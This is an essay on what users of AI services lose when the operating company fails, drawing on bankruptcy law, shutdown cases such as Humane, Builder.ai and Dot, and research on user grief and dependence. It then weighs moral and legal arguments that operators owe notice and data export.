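# What Users of AI Services Are Owed When the Company Behind Them Fails

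## How an AI service ends and what stops working

An AI service is a computer program that runs on remote computers and answers, advises, writes or acts for its users. Most chatbots, companion apps, note-taking assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) work this way. The operator is the company that runs the service and holds its users' accounts. Every reply uses a little computing power, so the service lasts only as long as somebody pays for it. Unlike a word processor on an old disk, a companion app usually stops working after its maker has gone.

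An operator fails when it can no longer pay for the service, whether or not a court becomes involved. Users may then lose the service overnight, and a buyer they have never heard of may acquire their records. Four duties could reduce the harm to users. Continuity means that the service keeps working, under a new operator or on the users' own machines. Data export gives users a copy of their records in a form that another service or person can use. An orderly shutdown gives users advance notice, help in moving elsewhere and knowledge of what will happen to their records. Escrow is a deposit with a neutral third party, who releases it to named beneficiaries when an agreed event such as insolvency occurs. How useful each duty is depends on which parts of the AI service have stopped, since several of them can stop separately.

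### The layers of a service

Users reach an AI service through an app, which may be a web page, a phone program or a device. Losing only the app is an inconvenience, since the records and the model still exist and somebody can build another way to reach them. An app that survives without them is almost useless. The start-up Humane sold the AI Pin, a small computer that clips to clothing and takes voice commands. When customers asked what the Pin would do once the company's servers were off, Humane answered that it would still show its battery level but would no longer respond to speech or give AI answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

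The service behind the app includes users' accounts and memory. A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the operator's software stores past chats, or a summary of facts about the user, and feeds the relevant parts back into the model with each new message. Without that stored text, the same model would respond to a user of three years as if they were new. Chats take up little space, so the operator can easily give users a copy, but owning the records does not guarantee getting them back. In *Who Owns Your Data*, Mehta describes how Nine PBS, a public broadcaster in St. Louis, lost access to about 50 terabytes of footage from roughly 70 years when its storage vendor became defunct. The vendor had arranged for the files to be kept in a data centre run by Iron Mountain, a storage company, which said it provided infrastructure and not access to the data. A judge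 initially sided with the station, but it still had trouble recovering its archive. Nine PBS was not using an AI service, but users of one are in much the same position, because one or two contracts separate them from whoever holds the disks.

A service also has a system prompt, a block of text that gives it its character. The operator's software sends this text to the model before the user's first message, setting a name, a manner and limits on what to discuss. On a companion service, the user may have written part of it, such as the character's life story, while the operator wrote the rest and keeps it hidden. A user who moves the chats elsewhere without the system prompt will get replies in a different voice. The full prompt may be a few pages long and is easy to copy if the operator agrees to release it.

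The weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are harder to replace. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Nobody can reconstruct lost weights from a description, and training again on the same data gives a similar model, not the same one. If an operator built its service on weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, the operator's failure destroys at most its own adjustments. Private weights are property that a failed company can sell. The US law firm Spencer Fane estimates, in *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), that a model heavily adapted to one field can represent tens of millions of dollars in computing and labour, and may be its owner's most valuable asset. The firm also warns buyers that some licences for training data let the supplier withdraw when the customer becomes insolvent, and that courts have not decided whether anyone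 may lawfully keep using a model trained on that data. US bankruptcy law limits such clauses, but Spencer Fane expects litigation over how far.

All of this usually runs on computing that the operator rents from a cloud company, and a failure tends to take effect there first. If the bills go unpaid, the cloud company can suspend the account, and every other layer stops working at once, though the files may survive on a disk for weeks. Popular services are not protected, because costs rise with use. Figgs AI, a service for role-play with invented characters, reportedly drew more than a million users before it closed in 2024. Its developers said that keeping it free had become too expensive, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch.

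Many operators don't train their own models. They forward each message to a model owned by another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, pay by the amount of text, and pass the answer on. If such an operator fails, the model still exists, but the operator's account with the supplier disappears, along with the memory and instructions that only the operator held. A competent programmer with copies of the memory and instructions could rebuild a simple service fairly quickly. The supplier may also withdraw or change the model while the operator is financially healthy.

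### Failure and four other endings

A user who finds a service gone may not care why it went, but the cause determines who is left to ask.

A solvent company may retire a product it no longer wants. OpenAI closed its video service Sora in March 2026 and moved the functions of Operator, an agent that browsed the web for its users, into ChatGPT, as InternetUA reports. After such a closure, the company still exists, has money for refunds and a reputation to protect, and can be held to account by regulators. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, examined Nest Labs, a maker of home devices. Nest had shut down the servers behind a $300 hub that shops were still selling eighteen months earlier. The FTC took no formal action, partly because Nest refunded its customers in full, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT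 Device?* (2025).

A sale passes the service or parts of it to a new owner, who may run it, absorb it or shut it down. A buyer of the whole company generally takes on its obligations, but a buyer of selected assets can often leave them with what remains of the seller.

A model update replaces the model's weights but keeps the operator, the app and the records. People used to the old model's manner can feel this as a real loss, but the operator can reverse it as long as it keeps the old weights. A government order stops the service for legal reasons while the operator still has money, and it can appeal, or change the product and return.

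When a service ends because the company fails, unlike in other endings, there may be nobody left with both the duty and the means to help users. Failure can be hard to distinguish from a sale or a change of direction, because failing companies are often sold and founders who have run out of money have an incentive to describe the closure as a change of direction.

### What a bankruptcy court does

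When a US company formally fails, it files a case under the federal Bankruptcy Code, which mainly serves to divide what is left among the people it owes. Everything the company owns when the case begins forms the estate, which for an AI operator includes the code, the brand, any model weights of its own and its rights in the stored records. Spencer Fane adds less obvious assets, such as customer-service logs, staff chat archives and people's ratings of the model's answers, which AI developers now buy as training text.

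Anyone the company owes money or another enforceable debt is a creditor, and creditors are paid in a fixed order. Lenders with security over particular assets come first, up to the value of those assets. Next come the costs of the insolvency case, then priority claims such as recent wages and taxes, then everyone else in proportion to what they are owed. Shareholders receive whatever is left, usually nothing. A subscriber who paid for a year in advance is a creditor for the unused months, and US law gives some consumer prepayments priority up to a cap. Someone who used a free service may have no claim to money at all.

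Failing companies mostly choose between Chapter 7 and Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Under Chapter 7, a trustee closes the business and sells what is left. Under Chapter 11, management normally stays in charge and keeps the business running while it reorganises or finds a buyer, so users may keep their service for weeks or months. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, filed under Chapter 11 in October 2026. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would stay open while it looked for a buyer and would close if none came forward.

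Filing for bankruptcy triggers the automatic stay, an immediate freeze on lawsuits, seizures and most other attempts to collect old debts. A cloud company cannot cut off service over a bill from before the filing without the court's permission, though it can expect payment for new use. The stay does not by itself return money that a lender took the week before.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell assets with the court's approval, usually free of earlier claims against them. If selling personal information would break the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. The judge must consider the ombudsman's report but, as Spencer Fane points out, the ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

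The company or its trustee can also reject unfinished contracts, meaning those under which both sides still have substantial obligations. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other party gets a claim for damages, which ranks with the claims of ordinary unsecured creditors. A promise of lifetime access or ninety days' notice could be rejected, and the user would then be paid the same share of their claim as those creditors.

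In the UK, administration is roughly equivalent to Chapter 11, except that an outside insolvency practitioner takes control. Liquidation is roughly equivalent to Chapter 7. EU countries have their own procedures, but common rules determine which country's courts take the lead, and a 2019 directive requires each country to offer companies a way to restructure early.

### Humane and Builder.ai

On 18 February 2025 Humane announced that HP would pay $116 million for its software platform, its patents and the services of most of its staff. HP did not take the AI Pin business, whose customers had paid about $700 for the basic model and $24 a month for the service. Nolan (2025) reports in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* that Humane urged owners to download their data and offered refunds only to those still inside the 90-day return period, who had to apply by 27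 February. According to the timetable Humane gave its customers, quoted in Gruber (2025), the Pins would lose their connection to the company's servers at noon Pacific time on 28 February, ten days after the announcement, and Humane would permanently delete all customer data at the same time.

A shortage of money does not explain those terms. In August 2024 a company source told the news site The Verge that customers had about 7,000 Pins. Consumer Reports calculates that refunding as many as 8,000 would have cost $5.6 million, less than five per cent of what HP paid. Consumer Reports, which campaigns for buyers, argued that HP should refund everyone. It conceded that buying only assets had strengthened HP's case for owing the owners nothing, but pointed out that courts make exceptions when an asset sale is in effect a merger, and that HP was taking the Pin's operating system and Humane's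 leaders, leaving next to nothing of Humane. Humane's users got a short warning and a way to export their data, but their service ended while its software went to a new owner.

Builder.ai, a London company that used AI and human programmers to build apps for businesses, had been valued at about $1.5 billion. In May 2025 a lender, Viola Credit, seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, its chief executive told Bloomberg Government (*Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025). The company announced its insolvency on 20 May. Three days later its website was blank apart from two email addresses, and a commenter on its LinkedIn page was asking what it was doing to get customers the code for apps they had paid for (Combs, *Builder.ai blame game begins after AI start-up goes insolvent*, 2025). One comment is weak evidence of how many customers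 lost their work. But many were at risk, since the company had more than 500 client apps in progress in 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

That article also corrects a widespread story that Builder.ai's AI was really 700 programmers in India. Former employees described a working code generator, built by about 15 engineers, that used OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The licensed models were therefore never in danger, but the company had large computing debts. Its chief executive reportedly told staff that it owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million, according to Financial Times figures cited by The Stack (2025).

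The formal process did little to help customers quickly. Builder.ai entered Chapter 7 in Delaware with a filing dated 2 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). This was well after the seizure, so the automatic stay came too late to keep the cash in the company. In Britain, the promised administrators had still not been appointed two months after the collapse. BusinessCloud (2025) found that around 200 former UK employees could not claim state redundancy money, because the Insolvency Service needs a case number that only formal proceedings produce. On 17 July another creditor, Unity Marketing, asked the High Court to wind up the company under its older name, Engineer.ai, according to The Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2025). Employees at least have a statutory scheme, whereas customers who wanted their code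 had two email addresses to contact. A duty that relies on the operator having cash on its last day would not have helped those customers.

### Closures without a court case

Many failing start-ups never go to court. Bankruptcy costs money, so when little is left for creditors, the founders may pay what debts they can and dissolve the company, or hand its assets to a private agent who sells them for the creditors. No judge then has to approve a sale, and no trustee takes charge. A trustee would work for the creditors and not for users as such, but without a court case users lose the public filings and a place to object, and learn only what the founders choose to tell them.

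Several companies have announced the closure of their own AI services in 2026. InternetUA lists Yupp, a site for comparing AI models, which stopped in March; Huxe, which turned text into podcast-style audio, in May; and Relay, a tool for automating office work. Three later announcements included dates and some help for users. Ollie, an assistant for families, could not raise further funding (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). Mem, a note-taking service, notified its users that it was closing (Moody, 2026, *Mem is shutting down*). Anything, a tool for making apps without writing code, will have its databases and code deleted by the company after the export period (Chen, 2026, *Anything Shuts Down AI App Builder After $100M Valuation*).

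| Service | Announcement | Last date for users | Notice | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | 18 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | 10 days | Download data; claim a refund on recent purchases |
| Builder.ai | 20 May 2025 | Website blank by 23 May 2025 | 3 days at most | Write to an email address |
| Ollie | By 31 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | About a week | Export by instructions sent as a text; refund for unused months |
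| Mem | 16 November 2026 | 15 January 2027 | 60 days | Move notes with the company's help |
| Anything | 6 December 2026 | 4 March 2027 | 88 days | Export projects or move them to another platform |

Anything and Builder.ai sold broadly similar products, but Anything's customers have nearly three months to do what Builder.ai's customers had no evident way of doing. The difference is when the founders stopped, because a company that closes with money in the bank can pay for servers through a notice period. These cases probably make the sector look better than it is, since reporters can more easily find a closure with a farewell note than a small service that stops loading.

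Some companies that offer AI services enter formal bankruptcy. Character.AI had chosen a buyer for its app and 21 million user accounts by early December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The social network WeAre8, which uses AI to moderate posts, has entered Chapter 11 in Delaware. It has more than $32 million of debt and plans to sell all its assets, according to Law360's *AI-Moderated Social App Hits Ch. 11 With $32M Debt*.

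A company's data can also be sold when it closes quietly. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that firms that help failed start-ups wind down are selling the start-ups' code and workspace data to AI laboratories. Workspace data can include what customers wrote to the company. Privacy law still applies to these sales, but outside bankruptcy no court will appoint an ombudsman to review them first.

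## Which users are dependent, and what they lose

When an operator fails, most of its users can replace what they lose the same day, but a few are in serious trouble. Notice, data exports and continued service all cost money that a failing company is short of, so it matters who those few are.

A user is dependent on a service if, were it to stop without notice, they would suffer serious harm before they could get an adequate substitute working. The shortest notice that would protect them is the time they need to set up the substitute minus the time they can go without the service before serious harm sets in. Suppose a translator needs six weeks to rebuild her glossaries and instructions in another program, and can turn down work for one week before she misses her rent. She needs at least five weeks' notice, so the ten days that Humane gave its customers would have been too short.

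A user's dependence in this sense changes when a competitor launches an equivalent service, and an operator can reduce it by providing a usable export. If the translator had her glossaries in a file, she might be working again within a week, and would then not be dependent.

The weak point in the definition is "serious harm", because it is unclear when grief qualifies. Lost income, untreated illness and being unable to run one's own household clearly do. Counting every user who would be sad would include most people who are fond of a companion app and would not help in deciding whom to protect first, but excluding grief altogether would leave out people who become suicidal. A workable test is whether grief stops someone from sleeping, working or staying safe, though an operator cannot easily tell in advance which users would meet it.

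Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, even though operators can count them. Someone who chats with invented characters for three hours an evening may move to another site without much regret, while someone who uses an assistant twice a month to answer official letters in a language they read badly may miss an important deadline if the service closes.

Liking a product is also a poor guide to dependence. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 users of the companion app Replika to imagine that it no longer existed, and then to imagine the same of six other things, including their favourite app, car and pet. Users expected to be as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika (about 75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) and less than a pet (75).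 People who spent more hours with something expected to mourn it more, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for hours. These were predictions about an imagined loss, and the sample leans towards enthusiasts because the researchers recruited through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive.

### What different users lose

Emotionally dependent users rely on a service for comfort, company or a sense of being understood. They lose a particular character, with its manner and its memory of them, and a copy may not help. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines Reddit posts about teenagers and companion chatbots. One user could have recreated a character on another service but did not expect it to feel like the same companion. According to the paper, a companion's identity depends partly on the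 model's behaviour and on habits built up over time, which a character profile and a chat log do not carry.

Users are clinically dependent when a therapy program, or the software an implant relies on, is part of their treatment, and their symptoms can return if it stops suddenly.

Practical dependence means relying on an AI service for work or daily life. A blind person who uses an AI app to read post and medicine labels loses some independence as soon as the app stops working, though another app may restore it within the hour. At work, the slowest part of recovering is usually redoing what the user had built around the service. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a creative professional who had worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o model as a partner and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Users in the same position had learned the model's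 quirks and designed their working methods around its output, and they had to do much of that again.

Delegated dependence is newer. An agent may hold a user's passwords, pay their bills, answer their email and keep track of what is due. If it stops, payments go out late or not at all, and the user may not have a list of what was pending. They may also have to change every password the agent held, because copies may still be on the failed company's servers. A user can depend on an agent this way without feeling attached to it or opening the app often, so measuring attachment or hours of use would not identify them. The studies of loss described below cover companions and chatbots, so they provide little evidence about agents.

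### Hard cases

An office worker who uses AI assistants every day and has accounts with three equivalent ones is a heavy user but not a dependent one, because she can switch if one operator fails. She is less safe than she appears if all three operators forward her messages to the same supplier's model, because that supplier could stop all three at once. She is also less safe if only one of them holds her two years of project notes.

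A man who lives alone and talks to one companion for twenty minutes each evening is a more difficult case. His use is light and he can download a rival app in minutes, but replacing the companionship can take months. In another survey by De Freitas and colleagues, of 101 people recruited in Replika forums, users rated their relationship with their Replika as closer, more satisfying and more supportive than the one with a close friend. Only a close family member scored higher. The researchers thought this sample was probably more reclusive than average, so it is a poor guide to all users but a fair guide to people like him. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) draws on months of correspondence with an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a corrupting software update after a six-month relationship. Her case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how common it is.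 The man who lives alone probably does count as dependent, but having one companion does not by itself make someone dependent. Some people make companions out of boredom or for self-expression, as the researcher Jaime Banks points out in a Syracuse University iSchool article, and they may have plenty of other company.

The third user is harmed by the dependence itself. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by a user who kept choosing the chatbot over revising for exams, and by another who kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Such users are still owed something when the service closes, because a sudden stop can hurt them badly. Doctors usually reduce long-term sedatives gradually, even for patients who should never have started them. This user therefore counts as dependent but needs a different remedy, since keeping the service going would prolong the problem,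 whereas a gradual reduction with support might end it.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Despite this phase-out, several users called the ban "absolute hell", as *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Posts from those weeks cannot show whether the same teenagers were better or worse off by the spring.

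### Soulmate and Replika

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice. In the days before and after, Banks put open-ended questions to 58 of its users. Most described the experience as emotionally and technically complicated and spoke of a death, some metaphorically and others literally. Many prepared for the end together with their companions, and most coped by saving the character so they could recreate it elsewhere. One user, Mike, told Banks that he was heartbroken at losing his companion, Anne, and hoped she could come back, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Some users were only disappointed.

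Banks's study is valuable because she reached people while they were losing their companions. It had no comparison group and its 58 participants chose to take part, so it shows what the loss can be like for people who want to talk about it, but not what share of Soulmate's users grieved or for how long.

Replika's users lost part of what their AI companions could do, even though the company stayed in business. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for all users without warning, and companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

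De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing phrases from a mental-health dictionary, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 in total to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent, but remained small. The dictionary is also imprecise. When the researchers read 100 posts on serious mental-health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles and 24 linked them to the perceived loss of the Replika. Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

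To test cause and effect, the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some read that an update had left their companion cold and uninterested in them, and others read that nothing had changed. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 in the first group and 8 in the second. When the company also offered a way back to the old version, expected mourning after the cold update fell to 39, still well above the level with no change.

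In a further experiment, participants who imagined an upgrade that let their companion talk to thousands of people at once, and love hundreds of them, scored 40 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. Those who imagined only an improvement in language skills scored 21. A buyer could therefore keep a companion app running, improve it by every technical measure and still upset the users it bought the app to keep. Both experiments used short imagined scenarios, so they are better evidence of what causes grief than of how severe real grief would be.

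### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

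The protests are the best evidence of practical and emotional dependence in the same group of users. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 13 per cent described practical reliance, such as a workflow built around the model, and 27 per cent described attachment to it. Some 6 per cent described both, and most posts fitted none of Lai's categories. These percentages count posts, not people, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate. The reaction was not confined to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked for the earlier model back.

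Wu collected far more material, 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People's reasons for wanting the model kept included a long-standing relationship with it, doubts about the replacement, and objections to how OpenAI had made its decision. A #keep4o post may therefore come from a dependent user or from a customer angry at losing a choice. Lai found the same mixture, with users demanding a right to pick the model they talk to.

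Many protesters said that the newer models were cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that empathy had not changed. If the successors were about as empathetic, users missed a familiar voice, and a technically equal substitute would not have spared them the loss. The paper also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, loud protest may partly reflect unhealthy attachment, so an operator cannot measure need by the volume of complaints alone.

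### What happens across many closures

To look for a pattern across services, Do and colleagues listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which an operator changed, restricted or closed a companion or chatbot. For 19 of them, they compared a total of about 7.1 million posts and comments in the services' Reddit forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to judge whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. They also used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to check for wider trends.

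At the moment of change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6 per cent. Suicidal expression rose by about 12 per cent, although the range of plausible values just includes no change. The increase in suicidal expression was larger, by 46 per cent in odds, when the operator had taken away something the relationship relied on, as a closure always does, than when it had left the relationship intact.

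These figures describe forums, not individuals. After a shock, distressed people may post more while contented ones go quiet, which would raise the rate even if nobody's health had changed. The software was about 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but with something as rare as suicidal language, false alarms can easily outnumber true cases. Fourteen days is also too short to show who recovered.

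Poonsiriwong and colleagues help explain why people in the same forum react so differently. They closely read about 800 posts about endings from five Reddit communities, and more than four-fifths of the posts they drew on came from the Character.AI forum. People who gave their companion a name and a gender tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool were annoyed and asked whether anyone else was having the same problem. Users who thought the change was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to repair the companion, whereas those who thought it was final were more likely to look back and move on. A company in Chapter 11 that is still looking for a buyer cannot honestly tell its users whether the change is final.

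None of these researchers can say how many users are dependent. Forum posts leave out people who lost a companion and said nothing, whether because they didn't mind or because they were too unwell. Researchers also can't easily tell whether an unhappy poster was already unhappy, as some probably were, since loneliness is a common reason for starting to use a companion. A sound estimate would require questioning a random sample of one service's users before and after it shuts down, and normally only the operator could draw that sample. Even a tiny share would matter. Character.AI has about 12 million active users a month, according to figures from the broadcaster KQED cited by EshAlora (2026) in *What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?*, so one dependent user in a thousand would mean 12,000 people.

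### Dot, and what notice can do

Dot, a companion app from the start-up New Computer, gave its users more time than Soulmate had. Its founders announced in September 2025 that their visions had diverged and that the app would go offline on 5 October. Users had a month to save their chat logs and, in the founders' words, "to say goodbye", according to Wilkins in *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy*. The founders acknowledged that many people would be losing a friend. The logs preserved only part of what made Dot work. AI Engineer, which profiles AI companies, reports that Dot turned conversations into structured memories, each with dates and a status, and looked up the relevant ones as it replied. A user who took the logs to another service would have needed it to build similar memories from the raw text.

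| What users lost | When | Notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play | February 2023 | None | From 24 March, restore it if they had joined before February |
| Soulmate | 2023 | About a week | Copy the character themselves |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 2025 | None | Paying users could soon return to it |
| Dot | October 2025 | A month | Save chat logs |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for good | February 2026 | About two weeks | Move to a newer OpenAI model |

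The founders of Dot, an AI companion app, chose to give users a month's notice before shutting it down. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) observes that few norms or rules require companies to plan for continuity or help users when withdrawing a companion.

The evidence on whether notice eases the loss is mixed. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication beforehand made no clear difference on the day, but depression then worsened in the forums where communication had been poor, relative to the others. Practical help, such as an export, a refund or continued access to an old model, had a clearer link with how people felt. Where the operator offered none, the immediate rise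 in loneliness was larger, by 49 per cent in odds. Operators had offered such help in only 8 of the 30 events, so the comparison rests on few cases. The finding is consistent with the behaviour of Soulmate's users, most of whom spent their week saving a character that the company had given them no means to keep.

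## Whether users are owed anything, and by whom

Users can lose a great deal when a service closes, even if nobody has wronged them. When a café shuts, its regulars lose a place to meet, but few people would say the owner owes them more than a sign on the door. The founders of Dot gave their users a month's notice. To show that they owed this notice, and were not just being kind, one has to connect the users' loss with something the founders did.

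### The argument

One argument makes the connection like this:

1. The operator invited people to rely on its service.
2. Some users reasonably did so.
3. A sudden stop seriously harms those users.
4. The operator could have prevented much of that harm cheaply in advance.
5. The operator therefore owes those users protection against a sudden stop.

The argument covers only users who depend on the service, since the others can replace it before they are seriously harmed. Giving dependent users notice and a usable copy of their records will often protect them without keeping the service running. The conclusion also requires a moral rule that the premises leave out, which is that whoever invites reliance must guard against the losses it may cause. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Robert Goodin defend versions of that rule for different reasons.

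Breaking a promise might be wrong because it damages a useful social practice, or because it directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints, as Scanlon (1998) explains in *Promising*. Scanlon takes the second view, and his theory also covers expectations raised without a promise. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, gives the example of a friend who tells you that tomorrow is his day off and he should be able to drive you to the airport. He has promised nothing and may change his mind, but if he learns that he has to work, he must warn you in time, because otherwise you will miss your flight.

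Scanlon's Principle L, for loss prevention, generalises the example. Anyone who intentionally or negligently leads another person to expect something, and has good reason to believe that the person will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning, fair compensation or doing what the person expected may each be enough.

Principle F, for fidelity, is stricter. It applies when one person deliberately gives another an assurance that the other wants, and both know this. The first person must then do what they said, unless the other releases them or some special justification applies. A warning is not enough. The other person need not have acted on the assurance, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out. In Scanlon's example, a man asks an old acquaintance to promise not to tell an embarrassing story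 about him. The man would have behaved no differently without the promise, but the acquaintance still wrongs him by telling the story.

An operator that sells "lifetime access" probably comes under Principle F, and owes the service even to a buyer who logs in twice a year. An operator that only encourages people to use its app every day is more like the friend with the car. Under Principle L, it must take reasonable steps to protect users who stand to lose something significant, which is all the argument requires. Judith Jarvis Thomson would narrow the first group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treated a promise as an invitation to plan around what the promisor will do, and thought that breaking it wrongs only someone who suffers a loss as a result. On her view, the twice-a-year user may be owed a refund but has little else to complain of.

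Principle F has serious critics. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines a school leaver, Jacob, whose father fears that he will enlist in a war. Jacob reassures him without promising anything, explaining that he objects to the war, has recurring shin splints and is going to university with his girlfriend. The relationship then ends, he changes his mind about the war, and he prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn thinks that Jacob, having made no promise, does not owe it to his father to stay out of the army, even though he seems to have met every condition of Principle F. If so, a blog post about a company's long-term plans does not oblige it to keep a service running, however much the post reassured users. That seems right, and it does not undermine Principle L, since Jacob should presumably still tell his father before he goes.

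Another complaint is that Scanlon's theory is circular, because the promisee expects the promisor to perform because the promisor is obliged to, but the promisor is obliged only because the promisee expects it. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, and Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, defend revised versions of the theory against this objection. The dispute doesn't apply to most users of AI services, who expect the app to work tomorrow because it worked today and have never thought about what the operator is obliged to do.

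In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that people acquire special responsibilities towards others to the extent that those others depend on them or are vulnerable to their choices. Promises are one case among many. *Promises and Contracts* explains that, on his account, promises bind because other people plan around them and suffer if they are not kept.

*The Vulnerability Principle*, another essay on Goodin's book, breaks vulnerability into its parts: who is vulnerable, to whom, which of their interests is at risk, and what power the other party has over that interest. The man who lives alone and talks to one companion every evening is vulnerable to its operator, which holds the memory and the system prompt and can keep, delete or hand them over. A rival chatbot company has no such power, so it owes him nothing in particular. Goodin's principle also covers some users whom Scanlon's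 might miss. An operator may never have led anyone to expect that its general assistant would read medicine labels, but once it learns that blind customers use the assistant for this, they are vulnerable to its decisions.

Many people find it hard to accept that a duty can arise without agreement. Under voluntarism, special duties come only from commitments the duty-bearer has chosen to make. This view gives an operator little defence, because the operator chose to launch the service, advertise it and accept each new account. It is a better defence for companies that never dealt with the users.

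### What the law already recognises

Promissory estoppel is the closest legal equivalent. It allows a US court to enforce a promise that nobody paid for if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy to what fairness requires. In Ricketts v. Scothorn (Nebraska, 1898), a man gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she left her job. He died before paying, and the court held his executor to the promise.

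Few users of AI services could win a claim based on promissory estoppel, because a court would first look for a promise, and months of reliable service are not one. A user who paid for lifetime access has a promise but can usually rely on ordinary contract law instead. Promissory estoppel would add most for a user with a free account who kept no copies of their conversations because the operator had told them they could always download them. In England, the doctrine generally works only as a defence, so that user could not sue on it.

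Ordinary negligence law offers users less, because courts seldom compensate people for purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness. One reason is that the number of claimants could be unlimited. That concern is weaker for an AI service because its operator has a list of every account, although a whole office may share one account.

In 2016 Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed that online companies that collect personal information and invite people's trust should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first because clients have to tell them private things and cannot easily check their work. The companies would have milder duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Companion and therapy apps fit Balkin's description well, since some people tell them what they have told nobody else. But his duties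 mainly concern how a company treats what it knows about people. Selling a user's confessions to an advertiser would breach them, while shutting down and safely deleting the confessions might not.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, objected in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and cannot be equally loyal to users whose data the company profits from. The conflict gets worse when the company fails, because creditors will want the best price for the records. Balkin's proposal is therefore a good argument for limiting the sale of records, but a much weaker one for continuing the service.

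### Objections to the premises

The first premise is that the operator invited reliance. The natural objection is that its terms of service disclaimed any promise. Such terms often allow an operator to stop at any time without notice. This matters on Scanlon's theory because, as Thomsen explains, people can avoid the duty of fidelity by adding that they may change their minds. Scanlon thinks the duty is fair partly because it is easy to avoid in this way.

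A disclaimer changes what people expect only if they notice it. An operator that puts one deep in a document it knows almost nobody reads, then sends daily notifications telling users how much their companion missed them, still leads them to expect the service to continue. Character.AI warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* that it might close, so nobody who read that could reasonably claim to have been assured that the service would last. They could still expect a warning before the servers went off, because a disclaimer of continuity does not tell users when the service will end. The disclaimer is a stronger defence in court, where US judges often enforce terms that users accepted with a click.

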